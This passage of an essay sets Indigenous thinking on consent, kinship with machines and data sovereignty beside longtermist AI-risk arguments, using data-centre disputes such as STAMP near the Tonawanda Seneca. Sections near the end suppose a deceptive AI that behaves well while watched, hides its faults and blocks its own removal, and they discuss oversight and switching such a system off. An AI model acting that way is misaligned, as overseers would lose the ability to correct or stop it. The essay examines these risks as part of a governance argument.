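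In July 2026, Indigenous delegates at a UN meeting in Geneva asked for the same standard to apply to data centres, as Gabay reported for Grist. A large AI data centre can draw 100 megawatts or more, enough for about 100,000 households. Maren Storslett, of the Sámi Parliament in Norway, told the meeting that data centres were already putting great pressure on Sámi territory. In Brazil, the Anacé people have asked federal authorities to cancel a $10 billion data centre for TikTok because, they say, nobody properly consulted them. Their leader, Roberto Anacé, complained that the project had set relatives against one another. A badly run approval process can therefore damage the bonds that Whyte thinks a people needs in a crisis, even before construction begins.

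Other nations want data centres. The Woodland Cree First Nation in Alberta has announced a 650-megawatt centre at an idle power plant and holds 51 per cent of the project. Turtle Talk's *Data Centers in Indian Country* (2026) reports that some tribes in the United States have rejected the largest centres, some have welcomed them and others have paused them to study the effects. Ironcloud's opinion piece for Time, *The Data Center Debate Taking Over Native American Tribes* (2026), finds that Native political candidates are also divided. Requiring consent lets each nation accept, refuse or pause a project. Kate Finn, an Osage citizen quoted in Mongabay's *AI is a double-edged sword for Indigenous stewardship, say U.N. experts* (2026), says Indigenous peoples consistently ask that developers respect their consent before data centres arrive.

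The Tonawanda Seneca Nation in western New York has opposed STAMP, a 1,250-acre industrial park next to its reservation, since 2005. Earthjustice's *Stopping a Proposed Manufacturing Megasite Near the Tonawanda Seneca Nation’s Land* explains that the Nation hunts, fishes and gathers medicines in the neighbouring Big Woods. The Nation fears that the noise, light and water use of a data centre at STAMP would harm the forest and its animals.

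In July 2025, the Nation and the Sierra Club, an environmental group, sued the county agency that runs the park over its approval of a data centre there. The agency withdrew the approval in September. The developer, Stream Data Centers, then proposed a complex more than twice as large and closer to the woods. The Nation and its allies responded with over 17 hours of testimony and 3,500 written comments, according to the Nation's statement in Global Justice Ecology Project's *Stop the STAMP Data Center on Seneca Land* (2026). As of 11 November 2026, the agency had not voted on the new plan.

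The proposed centre would cost $19 billion, and Stream wants $1.43 billion in sales tax exemptions, according to Orleans Hub's *NY puts one-year moratorium on large-scale data centers* (2026). For the earlier plan, the agency had proposed $801 million in tax breaks for 125 permanent jobs, or about $6.4 million a job. The agency is also leading the environmental review and could earn $76 million to $126 million in fees if its board approves the project, Investigative Post's *Genesee IDA has conflict of interest in STAMP data center* (2026) reports.

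The Nation has had many chances to comment on the project but no power to refuse it. Its legal right to stop the project is uncertain because the site lies just outside the reservation. The Nation relies on the 1794 Treaty of Canandaigua, which promises the Haudenosaunee the "free use and enjoyment" of their lands and which the United States broke by building the Kinzua Dam. In Central Current's *What Haudenosaunee resistance to reindustrialization means for ancestral lands*, the Nation's administrator, Christine Abrams, recalls the people who fought a land company for the territory nearly two centuries ago. "We were their future generation," she says, and she wants the Nation to do the same for the next seven generations.

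The Tonawanda Seneca have been saying no for 21 years, so there was time to ask them. The project's supporters talk mainly about jobs and investment, and their arguments don't depend on preventing harm from dangerous AI. The county wanted factories on the site long before anyone wanted a data centre there. The case tests whether the AI industry respects a refusal, but it isn't an example of overriding consent because of AI risk.

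Other Haudenosaunee communities face similar decisions. In September 2026, a town board voted 3–2 to clear the way for a 635-megawatt data centre in Massena, near the St Lawrence River (New York Almanack, *Officials Clear Path for Controversial Massena Data Center*, 2026). The Saint Regis Mohawk Tribal Council, whose territory of Akwesasne is close by, has formally opposed such development on or near its land (Rickert, *Saint Regis Mohawk Tribe Opposes Hyperscale Data Center Development Near Akwesasne*, 2026), but the board answers to the town's residents, not to the Mohawks.

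Secrecy makes consent harder to give. A council that doesn't know how much water a data centre will use can't give informed consent to it. Trahant (2026) argues in *Demanding better conversations about data centers* that no elected official should sign a non-disclosure agreement. In New Zealand, the Māori organisation Te Kāhui Raraunga has prepared material for tribal leaders on the effects of the largest data centres and what to consider before signing. In September, the United Nations (2026) published an article calling for consent at every stage of an AI system's life, from design to revision. This would let a people reconsider when a company changed its plan, as Stream did when it doubled the plan's size.

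### When there is no time to build trust

Whyte concedes that bonds of trust take time to develop and that ecosystems may not recover in the meantime. *Against Crisis Epistemology* describes a Haudenosaunee case in which Mary Arquette writes that her people killed too many beavers during the fur trade, and that some may wonder whether their communities will ever recover. Whyte admires this realism, but it is little comfort if the danger is human extinction, because a people can spend a century repairing its relationship with beavers only if it survives. If the AI Futures Project is right, waiting to repair the harm from two centuries of broken promises before acting on AI would mean acting too late.

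This objection is serious, and Whyte's essays don't answer it. It defeats the view that people must repair every relationship before they act, but not the requirement for consent, because asking a council about a particular project takes far less time than earning its trust. Whyte would reply that consent means little where one side has all the power. That is often true, but an unequal process still protects people better if they can refuse than if nobody asks them.

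People also accept that some emergencies override consent. Firefighters may pull down a house to stop a fire from destroying a town. They don't need the owner's permission, because the fire is visible, that particular house is in its path, and the town will burn while they look for the owner. The same reasoning wouldn't justify taking the land for a new fire station, even if they needed one urgently, because they could build it somewhere else.

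Suppose a new AI data centre would speed up safety research enough to cut the risk of extinction by one in a million. With 8.3 billion people alive, that would save 8,300 lives in expectation, before counting any descendants. Someone who decides by adding up lives could hardly let a neighbour's objection to noise block the project, and even someone who doesn't might hesitate to let it.

But the company would have to show that the centre would do more to improve safety than to speed up the danger, that the benefit depended on that site, and that asking for consent first would destroy the benefit. The last two would be especially hard to show, because the Woodland Cree plan is bigger than the 500 megawatts proposed at STAMP and its majority owner is an Indigenous nation that wants it. Finding a willing host may cost a company money and delay it by some months, but the Seneca have been told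 before that sparing their land would cost too much.

Developers also help create the shortage of time. By METR's estimate, most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic probably came from the company's use of AI in its own research. A developer that helps create the urgency can't use it as a reason to take what belongs to others without their consent. The developer will answer that its rivals are accelerating too, and that those people will be harmed whatever it does. That would be a good reason to help stop the acceleration, but it wouldn't justify adding to it.

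Greaves and MacAskill's near-absolute prohibitions may not cover taking a people's fishing ground, which is a grave wrong but perhaps not the sort of atrocity they had in mind. Without a separate rule about consent, a longtermist could justify the Dalles Dam if enough future lives were at stake.

### Building and restraining

Believing that dangerous AI is close is not by itself a reason to build faster. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts some of the shortest timelines, has also published proposals for slowing AI development. At the UN meeting, Rochelle Diver, a citizen of the Fond du Lac Band of Lake Superior Ojibwe, called the construction of AI infrastructure "an urgent situation" and asked for support for Indigenous-led moratoriums. The Seminole Nation of Oklahoma, the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians and the Sault Ste. Marie Tribe of Chippewa Indians, who also feel urgency, have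 already passed their own moratoriums to gain time to study and decide.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, acted quickly for a similar purpose on 14 July 2026, when she signed an executive order pausing large data centres for up to a year. Beveridge & Diamond's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026) explains that state officials must stop reviewing incomplete permit applications for centres of 50 megawatts or more while they prepare a general study of the environmental effects. The order will probably delay the STAMP project, but Ashley's *Plug Power announces land sale to Stream Data Centers* (2026) reports that a $142 million sale of land at the park to Stream is still going ahead, with a final deadline in March.

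Tech:NYC, which represents Meta, Google and other companies, replied that a year was "far too long" and would encourage companies to invest elsewhere, as BTPM's *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium* (2026) reports. This is the racing argument on a smaller scale. If every state accepts it, none will take a year to study the effects, and the companies will get the same centres with fewer conditions.

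Stopping someone from imposing a risk usually requires less justification than imposing one. If a council wrongly pauses a data centre, the company can still build it later, but if the council wrongly lets the company clear an old forest, nobody living will see the forest return. A pause on AI development is harder to reverse, because some people may die waiting for a cure that AI might have found. But most of them would die of diseases that already existed, whereas the developer would be adding a new danger.

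Restraint can still wrong people. On Mount Elgon, the rangers were enforcing a restriction when they kept the Benet from grazing their cattle in the forest. It matters whether those who make a rule restrain themselves and other powerful people or put the burden on people who had no part in causing the danger. With good evidence of a risk of losing control of AI, Canada might be right to halt every large data centre overnight, but the Woodland Cree would lose a project they mostly own. Canada could consult their existing government within days, or compensate them afterwards if the danger left no time for that.

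## What futures with AI do Indigenous thinkers imagine?

The Woodland Cree plan treats AI as a business that a nation can own. Other Indigenous thinkers, working mostly through fiction, art and design, have asked how people might relate to the AI systems they live with, including whether such a system could be somebody's relative. Their work is good evidence of what they hope for and fear, but not of what is likely to happen.

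### Indigenous futurisms

Indigenous futurisms are fiction, art and thought in which Indigenous people imagine futures from their own traditions. Grace Dillon, an Anishinaabe critic at Portland State University, coined the term in 2003, at first in the singular, as a tribute to Alondra Nelson's work on Afrofuturism (interview in Dillon and Neves, 2021, *Taking the Fiction Out of Science Fiction*). She added the "s" after 2012 with the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples in mind, because the "s" in "Peoples" had taken some thirty years of struggle to win.

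Dillon's anthology *Walking the Clouds* (2012) has five headings, which she regards as flexible. In "Native slipstream", space and time flow together like currents in a stream. "Contact" covers the arrival of strangers, a common science fiction theme that means something different to people whose ancestors experienced it. "Indigenous science and sustainability" is about knowing how to live in one place for generations, and "Native apocalypse" is about disasters that Indigenous peoples have already survived. The last heading, *biskaabiiyang*, means "returning to ourselves". Dillon, quoted in University of Alberta Library's *indigenous futurism* (2021), explains it as discovering how colonisation has affected you, discarding that baggage and recovering ancestral traditions in order to adapt to the present world.

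Her idea of time comes from the Anishinaabe word *kobade*, which describes a spiral of connections between generations in which spirit persons from the past and the future stand beside the living. She contrasts this with "extrapolative" fiction, a term she traces to the novelist Robert Heinlein, in which a writer draws a line from something in the past or present to a plausible future.

Helen Haig-Brown's short film *The Cave* (2010) treats time in a similar way. A bear hunter enters a cave and finds another world, where people speak by telepathy. A woman there tells him he isn't ready for this knowledge, and a clap of energy throws him back into the woods, where his horse is now a skeleton. Haig-Brown adapted the film from a recorded story of the Tsilhqot'in, a people of British Columbia. The nation gave its permission, and community members took part.

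In *The Cave*, advanced knowledge already exists rather than being left for someone to invent in the future, but the hunter isn't fit to have it and is sent home. Longtermists who believe in a time of perils have much the same worry about humanity, though there is nobody to turn AI developers back.

The *Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Position Paper*, edited by Lewis (2020), includes "Dreams of Kuanoʻo", a story by the engineer Michael Running Wolf (Northern Cheyenne). In the story, Hawaiʻi has regained its sovereignty, and its "Queendom" requires every visitor to use an AI guide called Kuanoʻo and to learn the islands' history and customs. People are penalised for speaking anything but Hawaiian in most public settings, and social credit scores keep their behaviour respectful.

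Kuanoʻo would give Hawaiians back some control over who does what on their islands, through tools that would also be useful to a permanent tyranny. Readers need not take it as a recommendation, but it shows that not all the futures Indigenous thinkers imagine with AI are gentle.

### Four minds or 10^45

Dillon's complaint about straight lines applies to some longtermist thinking, though she doesn't discuss longtermism in the interview. Bostrom's star count, for example, leaves out who the future people are, what language they speak and whom they remember. A longtermist can reply that the omission is deliberate, because the number measures only how much there is to lose and future people should decide for themselves how to live.

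Indigenous thinkers and longtermists probably disagree more about settling other planets than about space travel itself. Dillon grew up with stories of star peoples who came to Earth in what were basically "space canoes", and an organisation concerned with the International Space Station has invited her onto its advisory board. Settling other planets would dispossess no one if they are empty, which is a real difference from the Americas. But colonists often described inhabited land as empty, and someone who counts rocks as relatives might not call Mars empty even if nothing lives there.

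Digital minds appear in both literatures, but in very different numbers. Greaves and MacAskill's largest estimate, 10^45 lives, depends on them. In "Quartet", a sequence of poems by Jason Edward Lewis in the same 2020 collection, young Hawaiians grow up alongside three AIs. One is modelled on Hawaiian ideas of land, responsibility and family; one on the Blackfoot language, which describes flow rather than objects; and one on the nervous system of an octopus, whose arms are partly independent. The human and the three AIs make decisions together.

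Each mind in "Quartet" matters because it differs from the others and has a place among them, whereas minds with equal welfare are interchangeable in the longtermist sum. That doesn't make the larger future worse, because 10^45 minds could include a great many groups like the one in "Quartet".

### Can a machine join the family?

*Making Kin with the Machines*, the best-known Indigenous essay on AI, began as a contest entry responding to a manifesto by the technologist Joi Ito, who had praised efforts to design AI around human well-being. Lewis, Arista and colleagues (2018) objected that this still put humans at the centre. They proposed a wider "circle of relationships" that could include AI, and stressed that none of them spoke for their communities.

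Noelani Arista's Hawaiian section begins with a pun on *ʻāina*, the word for land. Arista writes it "ʻĀIna" to suggest that people should treat AI as they would anything that nourishes them. In the story behind this, a child called Hāloa was stillborn, and *kalo*, or taro, the Hawaiians' main food, grew from his buried body. A second child received the same name, and the care between the brothers fed all the generations that followed. Hawaiians still avoid arguing at meals that include *poi*, which is made from taro.

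Arista judges AI by *pono*, meaning what is correct, balanced and beneficial to everyone in a relationship. AI currently fails this standard because people imagine it as a tool or slave that adds to its developers' wealth and *mana* (power and prestige) while threatening the Earth's capacity to sustain life. Arista also asks what kind of *mana* AI itself might have, but leaves the question open.

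In the Cree section, Archer Pechawis reports more disagreement. Cree grammar divides things into animate and inanimate, and the division can shift. A record player is animate but a record is not, and some toys become animate only while a child plays with them. In early 2018, Pechawis raised the idea of AI as kin at a dinner party with mostly Native guests. Most of the guests opposed it, some vehemently. One wrote afterwards that AI was already an "exploitative, capitalist technology" and a poor candidate for kinship.

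Keith Goulet, a Cree knowledge keeper, was more willing. He immediately explained how to address an AI, using *nisîmis* for one that is like a younger sibling. When Pechawis asked whether he would accept an AI into his own circle, Goulet thought about it and said yes, but added that he would treat a baby giraffe differently from his baby grandchild. He also expected many Cree people to refuse altogether. Pechawis shares that expectation but still concludes that, in a Cree understanding, the machines are kin.

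In the Lakota section, Suzanne Kite asks whether machines already contain spirits, rather than arguing about which entities qualify. Kite explains that in Lakota thought, people can't create spirits, which come from elsewhere, so the familiar scene of an inventor bringing a machine to life makes little sense. Kite's grandfather, Standing Cloud, speaks of stones as ancestors who want to help. Since hardware is made of minerals, a relationship with AI is also a relationship with the mines they came from. This section has the clearest practical consequence of the three, which is that a company can't treat its chatbot well while ignoring the mines.

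### From an essay to guidelines

The essay led to two workshops on the Hawaiian island of Oʻahu in 2019. Thirty-five people accepted invitations, most of them Indigenous, from communities across North America, Australia, New Zealand and the Pacific, with a few Basques. The main funder was CIFAR, a Canadian research institute. The position paper that followed contains poems, prototypes and essays, because the participants didn't want to produce one "Indigenous perspective". Its nearest thing to a summary is a set of seven guidelines:

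- **Locality:** Developers should design AI with specific communities, so that it helps to care for them.
- **Relationality and reciprocity:** AI should reflect how humans and non-humans depend on one another. Each community decides what place AI has in its own circle.
- **Responsibility:** A system made with or for a community answers to that community first.
- **Protocol:** A people's customary rules of conduct should be the basis for rules about the use, role and rights of AI.
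- **Culture:** Designers should recognise that every technical system expresses somebody's values, including their own.
- **The whole supply chain:** The duty to do no harm runs from the extraction of materials to their return to the earth.
- **Data sovereignty:** Indigenous communities control their own data.

The stated goal of the guidelines is to help pass knowledge, ceremony and practice from one generation to the next. In one exercise, participants imagined a gathering of their community 50 to 100 years ahead and described the AI that people there would use, what it was made of and how it connected to their past. That is two to four generations, fewer than the seven in the Haudenosaunee teaching. The workshop notes also include the line "AI Safety: Responsibility to put things back". The note is too short to show what the speaker meant, but longtermists worry most about harm that can't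 be reversed.

None of the seven guidelines covers how to detect a deceptive system or stop one that resists, but the participants had more modest technology in mind. During the second workshop, an all-Indigenous team spent five days on a prototype app called Hua Kiʻi, meant to recognise an object and give the Hawaiian word for it. The team had to use existing software with non-Indigenous models of language built into it, and digital dictionaries that were often flawed products of colonial history.

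### An epistemology problem?

That difficulty is a small example of what Lewis, Whaanga and Yolgörmez (2024) think is wrong with the whole field. In *Abundant intelligences*, they argue that AI's builders recognise too few ways of knowing. They see this as a problem of epistemology rather than ethics, one that adding ethical rules at the end won't repair.

Lewis and colleagues mainly criticize Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of intelligence, which measures an agent's general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They object that this definition makes intelligence the property of a lone individual and overlooks the existing relationships the individual enters. They also point out that Legg and Hutter draw on a 1994 statement by Linda Gottfredson, which made claims about the average IQ of racial groups.

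The origin of a definition doesn't make it wrong, and the sentence Legg and Hutter quote from Gottfredson doesn't mention race. The objection about relationships is better. Much of what an AI system can do depends on what people have connected it to, such as a laboratory or a bank account, and a test of the system alone could miss this. But a new definition of intelligence wouldn't make a dangerous system safer, because a machine that is very good at achieving goals in many environments can do great harm whatever people call that ability.

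The research programme, also called Abundant Intelligences, has funding from March 2023 to February 2029. Lewis, of Concordia University in Montreal, directs it with Hēmi Whaanga of Massey University in New Zealand. Its founding page lists 48 researchers and collaborators at 13 universities and research institutes and eight community organisations. They work in local groups called "pods" in Alberta, Hawaiʻi and New Zealand, which bring engineers together with knowledge holders and language keepers.

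The programme is scheduled to spend its first two years combining methods, the next two imagining futures and the last two working on technical problems in AI. It is now in its fourth year, so its main technical phase begins in March 2027. The founding page lists expected outcomes, including prototypes, design guidelines and more Indigenous people with AI training. The claim that Indigenous knowledge systems can produce better AI is still largely untested, but the training could be valuable even if that claim turns out to be wrong.

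### What if the relative is lying?

Lewis and colleagues wrote in 2018 that machines with full human intelligence were a long way off, but that is no longer a safe assumption. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reports that breakthroughs in mathematics and reasoning have convinced industry insiders that superintelligence is imminent. An account of kinship with AI therefore has to allow for the possibility of a deceptive system that behaves well while people are watching so that it can pursue something else later.

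Pechawis fears "anonymous hyper-intelligences" that work for governments and corporations and act on the values behind past genocides, with even less public accountability. Pechawis isn't worried about losing control of a rogue AI like Skynet, which attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films. The fear is serious and close to Greaves and MacAskill's fear of a dictator with obedient AI, but Pechawis gives no reason to expect AI to obey. The essay suggests teaching self-aware AIs to speak Cree and perhaps inviting some into sacred ceremonies. A deceptive AI would probably learn very well too, so its success wouldn't show that it could be trusted.

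Kinship can exist without trust, but Whyte's idea of kinship includes it, so a machine that lied would be a bad relative and people could hold that against it. Krista Davidson (2020), who announced the position paper for CIFAR, quotes Lewis as saying that people should treat AI systems with respect and teach them to do the same in return. This places a demand on AI systems too, and they could fail to meet it.

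Kite describes the Lakota *huŋká* ceremony, which makes two people relatives and shows how demanding kinship can be. An ethnographer Kite quotes says that a person who wants to take part should first consider whether they can provide for the feasts, and should give away all their possessions. Giving up that much makes a promise easier to believe. An AI system owns nothing it would miss, and it may be able to copy itself, so it is hard to think of a gift that would prove its sincerity.

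The rule for removing chiefs in Parker's text of the Great Law suggests a different safeguard, although none of these writers applies it to machines. A chief who loses his title still belongs to his family. People could likewise take a job away from an AI system while accepting that they still owe it decent treatment. But the rule assumes that a chief's faults show in time and that he can't prevent his own removal. A deceptive and very capable AI might hide its faults and block its removal, so people who regard it as kin would still need engineers who could catch it lying and switch it off.

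Kite is uneasy about such methods, criticising an "epistemology of control" and warning that a way of thinking that can enslave one object can enslave anyone. Constantly monitoring a mind and testing it in invented situations could easily look like mastery. One answer is that families accept checks on relatives they love who hold dangerous jobs, such as the medical exam a pilot must pass.

Affection could instead make people careless. Someone who thinks of an AI system as a grandchild may explain away its lies or refuse to shut it down. Workshop participants foresaw a related problem, that elders might end up talking only to machines. The 2018 essay has no evidence on whether kinship makes people more or less careful with AI, though researchers could test this with ordinary users.

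### Handing over decisions

In November 2026, the heads of the leading AI companies were arguing about whether people should stay in charge. Mills reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, saying that people should drive much less once the car is safer than the driver. Mills also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said that society would want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI, but that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they decided worse. Meta's Alexandr Wang and OpenAI's Sam Altman spoke in favor of human control.

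Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that he distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as designing a cancer drug, and wrote that society should never give up self-determination for efficiency or security. Axios stood by its story. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that his post did not address his earlier remarks on the topic, although Castro writes that he cited essays and interviews in which he had defended democratic oversight.

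The kinship writers reject the idea that AI is just a tool, but they don't want it to rule either. One theme of the 2019 workshops was AI as *skabe*, from the Anishinaabe word for a helper at ceremonies, who is unobtrusive and respected but not in charge. That role reflects a distinction close to the one Amodei draws between doing a task and governing. "Quartet" goes further by having its three AIs share in the decisions.

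Amodei's stated position is also consistent with Whyte's account of dystopia, in which losing collective agency is a harm in itself. But "human control" does not specify which humans have control. Human decision-makers, a minister and a judge, decided against Te Whānau-ā-Apanui in their case over the Raukumara Basin. If AI stays under the control of a few governments and companies, Wang and Altman could get what they ask for and Pechawis's fear could still come true.

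Mills mentions a company slide from several years ago, revealed in litigation, that described Anthropic's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Dillon's story about a similar word illustrates that something can transform the world without having any right to rule it. When Europeans arrived, the Anishinaabe used *manidoo*, which can mean "spirits", for an event so amazing that it would change everyone's lives, and the newcomers assumed the Anishinaabe were calling them gods.

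People may not be able to control AI anyway. In September, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 per cent and said the company still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that people will stop understanding the systems that run their finance and politics. Kite is more at ease with what people can't understand, which the Lakota call *wakȟáŋ*, and makes it a basis for relationship. That attitude may be wise towards a stone, but it is harder to justify towards a system that manages people's pensions.

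### Refusing the future

Some Indigenous writers don't want to imagine futures with AI, or futures at all. Indigenous Action's *Rethinking the Apocalypse* (2020) calls itself an "Indigenous Anti-Futurist Manifesto". The US Social Science Research Council's citation library credits it to Klee Benally. The publisher of his book *No Spiritual Surrender* (2023) identifies him as Diné (Navajo). The manifesto asks why people find it easier to imagine the end of the world than the end of colonialism. It argues that Indigenous peoples already live in a future that colonisers imagined for them, often "for our own good", and rejects helping to design another.

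Benally still cares about descendants. The manifesto honours "coming generations" and names the seventh generation among its prophecies. It rejects linear time, along with any plan to reform the present order or bargain with the people who run it. Its addendum is written from an imagined time after attacks on power supplies and communications have made colonial rule impossible. Such attacks would also cut off dialysis and pumped water for Indigenous people who depend on them.

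The manifesto doesn't mention AI, but its argument would count against both longtermists and Abundant Intelligences, since both hope to improve a technology that colonial societies built. The position is consistent, and centuries of broken agreements give it some force. But a dangerous AI system, unlike a treaty, could affect Indigenous people without their agreement.

In *After the end of the world*, Chipato and Chandler (2023) doubt that the many scholars who now look to Indigenous and Black thought for futures beyond the modern idea of progress have left that idea behind. They discuss politics in an age of climate change, not AI. They suspect that these scholars expect people whom the modern world has dispossessed to rescue it, and that the violence that built it continues. They prefer an approach they call the "Black Horizon", which aims to dismantle the present world instead of designing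 a better one.

This criticism applies quite well to part of Abundant Intelligences, which aims to use Indigenous knowledge to help guide AI in general towards a "more humane future". That is a form of progress, and it would have Indigenous people fix something that others built. But the programme also aims to support Indigenous communities and their authority over their own technology, which doesn't depend on saving anyone else. Chipato and Chandler's alternative is also hard to apply to a risk of extinction. Even if solving problems is a modern habit, people who expect a dangerous AI system within a few years need to solve that problem.

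Chipato and Chandler also cite Delf Rothe, who complains that Western thinkers value Indigenous knowledge only as far as it helps white people survive. The organisers of the Oʻahu workshops similarly worried about outsiders picking out the ideas that suit them. To protect private knowledge, participants agreed to keep the recordings to themselves and to review the position paper before its release. Those precautions can't stop a company from publicly praising reciprocity without changing how it builds its models.

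## What would each approach have AI governance do?

Indigenous governments, scholars and advocates published a good deal of AI policy in 2025 and 2026. Most of it concerns who controls data, land and decisions, and very little addresses loss of control over AI or human extinction. People who worry about existential risk mainly propose capability evaluations, outside audits, thresholds and pauses. The two sets of proposals seldom conflict, mostly because they address different harms.

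### Data that belongs to a people

In 2004, the Havasupai Tribe sued the Arizona Board of Regents and Arizona State University after learning that researchers had also used its members' blood samples, given for research on type 2 diabetes, in unrelated genetic studies. *Avoiding the next digital divide* (Gray, Satterfield and colleagues, 2026) recounts the case, which ended in a settlement, and connects it with older losses, such as an 1890 recording of the Passamaquoddy language that the Passamaquoddy people could not access until the 1980s.

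Individual consent would only partly have solved the Havasupai's problem. A genetic study reveals things about relatives who never gave blood, and about the history of the whole tribe. Indigenous data sovereignty is the right of a people, as a people, to govern how others collect, interpret and use data about it. Its best-known statement is the CARE principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019 and which Stephanie Russo Carroll and colleagues explained in *The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* (2020):

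- **Collective benefit:** Indigenous peoples should gain from the use of their data.
- **Authority to control:** They decide how others may use it.
- **Responsibility:** Anyone who works with the data must show how that work supports the people's self-determination.
- **Ethics:** The people's rights and well-being come first at every stage, including future uses of the data.

The principles supplement an earlier set called FAIR, which asks researchers to make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. Making data reusable does not protect the people it comes from, as the Havasupai case showed. First Nations in Canada have had a similar standard to the newer principles for almost 30 years, called OCAP, for ownership, control, access and possession.

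AI makes these rules harder to apply after the fact. A laboratory can return a blood sample, but a developer usually can't remove one people's stories from a language model without retraining it, so consent has to come before training. In BetaKit's *How Indigenous technologists are building data sovereignty into AI*, the Diné geneticist Krystal Tsosie argues that communities' data is already on its way into these systems, and that the open question is whether the communities will govern what it becomes.

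### What First Nations and tribal governments want

On 3 December 2025, chiefs meeting in Ottawa adopted the Assembly of First Nations' *Support for a First Nations Approach to Artificial Intelligence* (2025) by consensus. They ordered a national strategy on AI and First Nations data by December 2026. They also want rules that follow the OCAP principles (ownership, control, access and possession), require payment to First Nations for the use of their data and knowledge, and make clear how any AI system is created and operated. Canada had set up a task force on its own AI strategy without giving the Assembly a seat.

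The chiefs' most specific demand is that Canada obtain the free, prior and informed consent of affected First Nations before using AI to deliver government benefits more efficiently. One of their examples is Jordan's Principle, under which First Nations children should get the care they need without waiting for governments to settle who pays. An AI system that wrongly refused a claim under this principle could seriously harm a child, and this could happen long before anyone builds a superintelligence.

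In the United States, Gray and colleagues drew on a September 2025 conference with 200 attendees, most of whom came from or represented tribal nations. In a survey, 84 per cent of respondents were already using AI in some way. The Cherokee Nation has an AI tool that searches its court decisions and executive orders, and its acceptable-use policy rules out replacing people with machines purely to save money. The nation has also banned the largest data centres on its lands, according to Turtle Talk. The Morongo Band of Mission Indians expects its leaders to master about 30 per cent of a new subject before they regulate it.

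One participant told the conference that "data is kin", because it represents people and their shared history. Tallgrass Institute's *From Tribal Digital Sovereignty to Values-Aligned Due Diligence* describes a November 2026 panel for investors where the phrase came up again. Traci Morris, one of Gray's co-authors, explained at the panel that when tribes consider their data, they can ask how they would care for a relative. This is a more practical use of kinship than treating an AI system as a relative, since a tribe can act on it by deciding who can access its data.

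Of these governments, the Seminole Nation of Oklahoma has come closest to pausing AI itself. In March 2026, its council voted 24–0 for a moratorium on "the advancement of generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) technology" as well as on large data centres within its territory, according to Native News Online's *First Tribal Council to Block Data Center Development on Tribal Lands*. The council member who wrote the resolution, identified as Kernell in KGOU's *As data centers eye Oklahoma, tribes weigh the costs* (2026), spoke of Indigenous identity and said that nothing could replicate the communication between people and their elders or children. This reason concerns ties between generations, not catastrophe. The moratorium also can't protect the Seminole from a dangerous system trained elsewhere.

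### From Montréal to the United Nations

In July 2026, the Quebec AI institute Mila and Abundant Intelligences held an Indigenous AI Gathering in Montréal. *An Indigenous AI framework* (2026), a newsletter from the Canadian news site BetaKit, describes talks and prototypes there but, despite its title, no announcement of a framework. Mila's *Building on Year One* (2026) doesn't mention a framework either. It lists three themes: how AI affects people's relations with one another, their lands and future generations; data sovereignty and Indigenous-owned infrastructure; and the protection of cultures and languages.

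Besides the usual options of forging ahead and pausing, the newsletter describes a third, in which Indigenous communities run smaller, open-source models that use less energy. One prototype, LandLens, helps a nation assess a proposed development by gathering data on the combined effects of earlier ones. This may be a good plan for the communities, but it doesn't address what anyone should do about the largest companies' models, which are the ones that might escape control.

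A more permanent result came in May, when Mila (2026) and CIFAR created an Indigenous AI Advisory Circle. Its advice will inform Indigenous AI programmes across Canada. Miole and Park ask for more than advice in their September article for the United Nations. They want the bodies that set standards, audit systems and review risks to include Indigenous people as decision-makers rather than just consult them. They also want institutions to ask who "has the power to say no", and they want some knowledge never to be digitised.

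Hindou Oumarou Ibrahim, a Chadian environmental activist and former chair of the UN Permanent Forum on Indigenous Issues, would apply consent more widely. In Dialogue Earth's *Q&A*, she asks world leaders to require it at every stage, from mining the minerals to deploying the system in a community. She thinks AI governance rests on a Western, human-centred idea of risk that covers misinformation, jobs, discrimination and security but neglects the natural systems that economies depend on. She isn't against the technology, but she warns that using AI to monitor a forest doesn't make up for an AI industry that destroys forests. In Chad, herders have combined their own knowledge with AI predictions to anticipate drought and protect migration routes.

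### Kaitiakitanga and hózhó

*Incorporating indigenous knowledge systems into AI governance* (Ray and Ray, 2026) tries to derive rules for AI from Māori kaitiakitanga, or guardianship, and from *hózhó*, a Navajo principle of harmony, balance and beauty that covers physical, mental, spiritual and social well-being together. It recommends compulsory Indigenous representation in AI policymaking, culturally appropriate data rules, and community-led impact assessments. A 2024 preprint with almost the same title also proposes an Indigenous AI ethics council and Indigenous-led tribunals focused on repairing harm.

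A company could accept most of these recommendations without having heard of either principle. Mongabay's *In AI race, Indigenous values could guide environmental issues, researchers suggest* (2026) reports a more distinctive idea, that people could use Indigenous ecological knowledge to question whether a model's size justifies its environmental impact. A rule based on this idea would restrict some training runs that worry longtermists, but for a different reason. It would no longer restrict them if developers learned to build dangerous systems with little energy.

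The evidence for the proposals is thin. Ray and Ray claim in their abstract that including Indigenous knowledge prevents projects from failing, but Mongabay reports that they regard their mechanisms as theoretical until communities have tested them. The preprint also contains simple factual errors, such as placing Jason Edward Lewis at the University of Toronto instead of Concordia.

Karaitiana Taiuru, a New Zealand expert on Indigenous data sovereignty, told Mongabay that treating kaitiakitanga and hózhó as "equivalent units" in a comparison is itself colonial, because it loses what is particular to each. The Navajo activist Nicole Horseherder doubts that anyone could translate knowledge built up over thousands of years into AI. Taiuru still wants Indigenous people to take part in AI governance, because he fears that those who stay silent will be left behind.

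### Where are loss of control and extinction?

The Assembly of First Nations' resolution, Miole and Park's article, Ibrahim's interview and Gray and colleagues' paper don't mention AI escaping human control or causing human extinction. Gray and colleagues use the word "extinction" only for languages. The 2024 preprint mentions "existential risks" once, in a list of problems that AI governance should address. Mila's summary of its gathering doesn't mention them.

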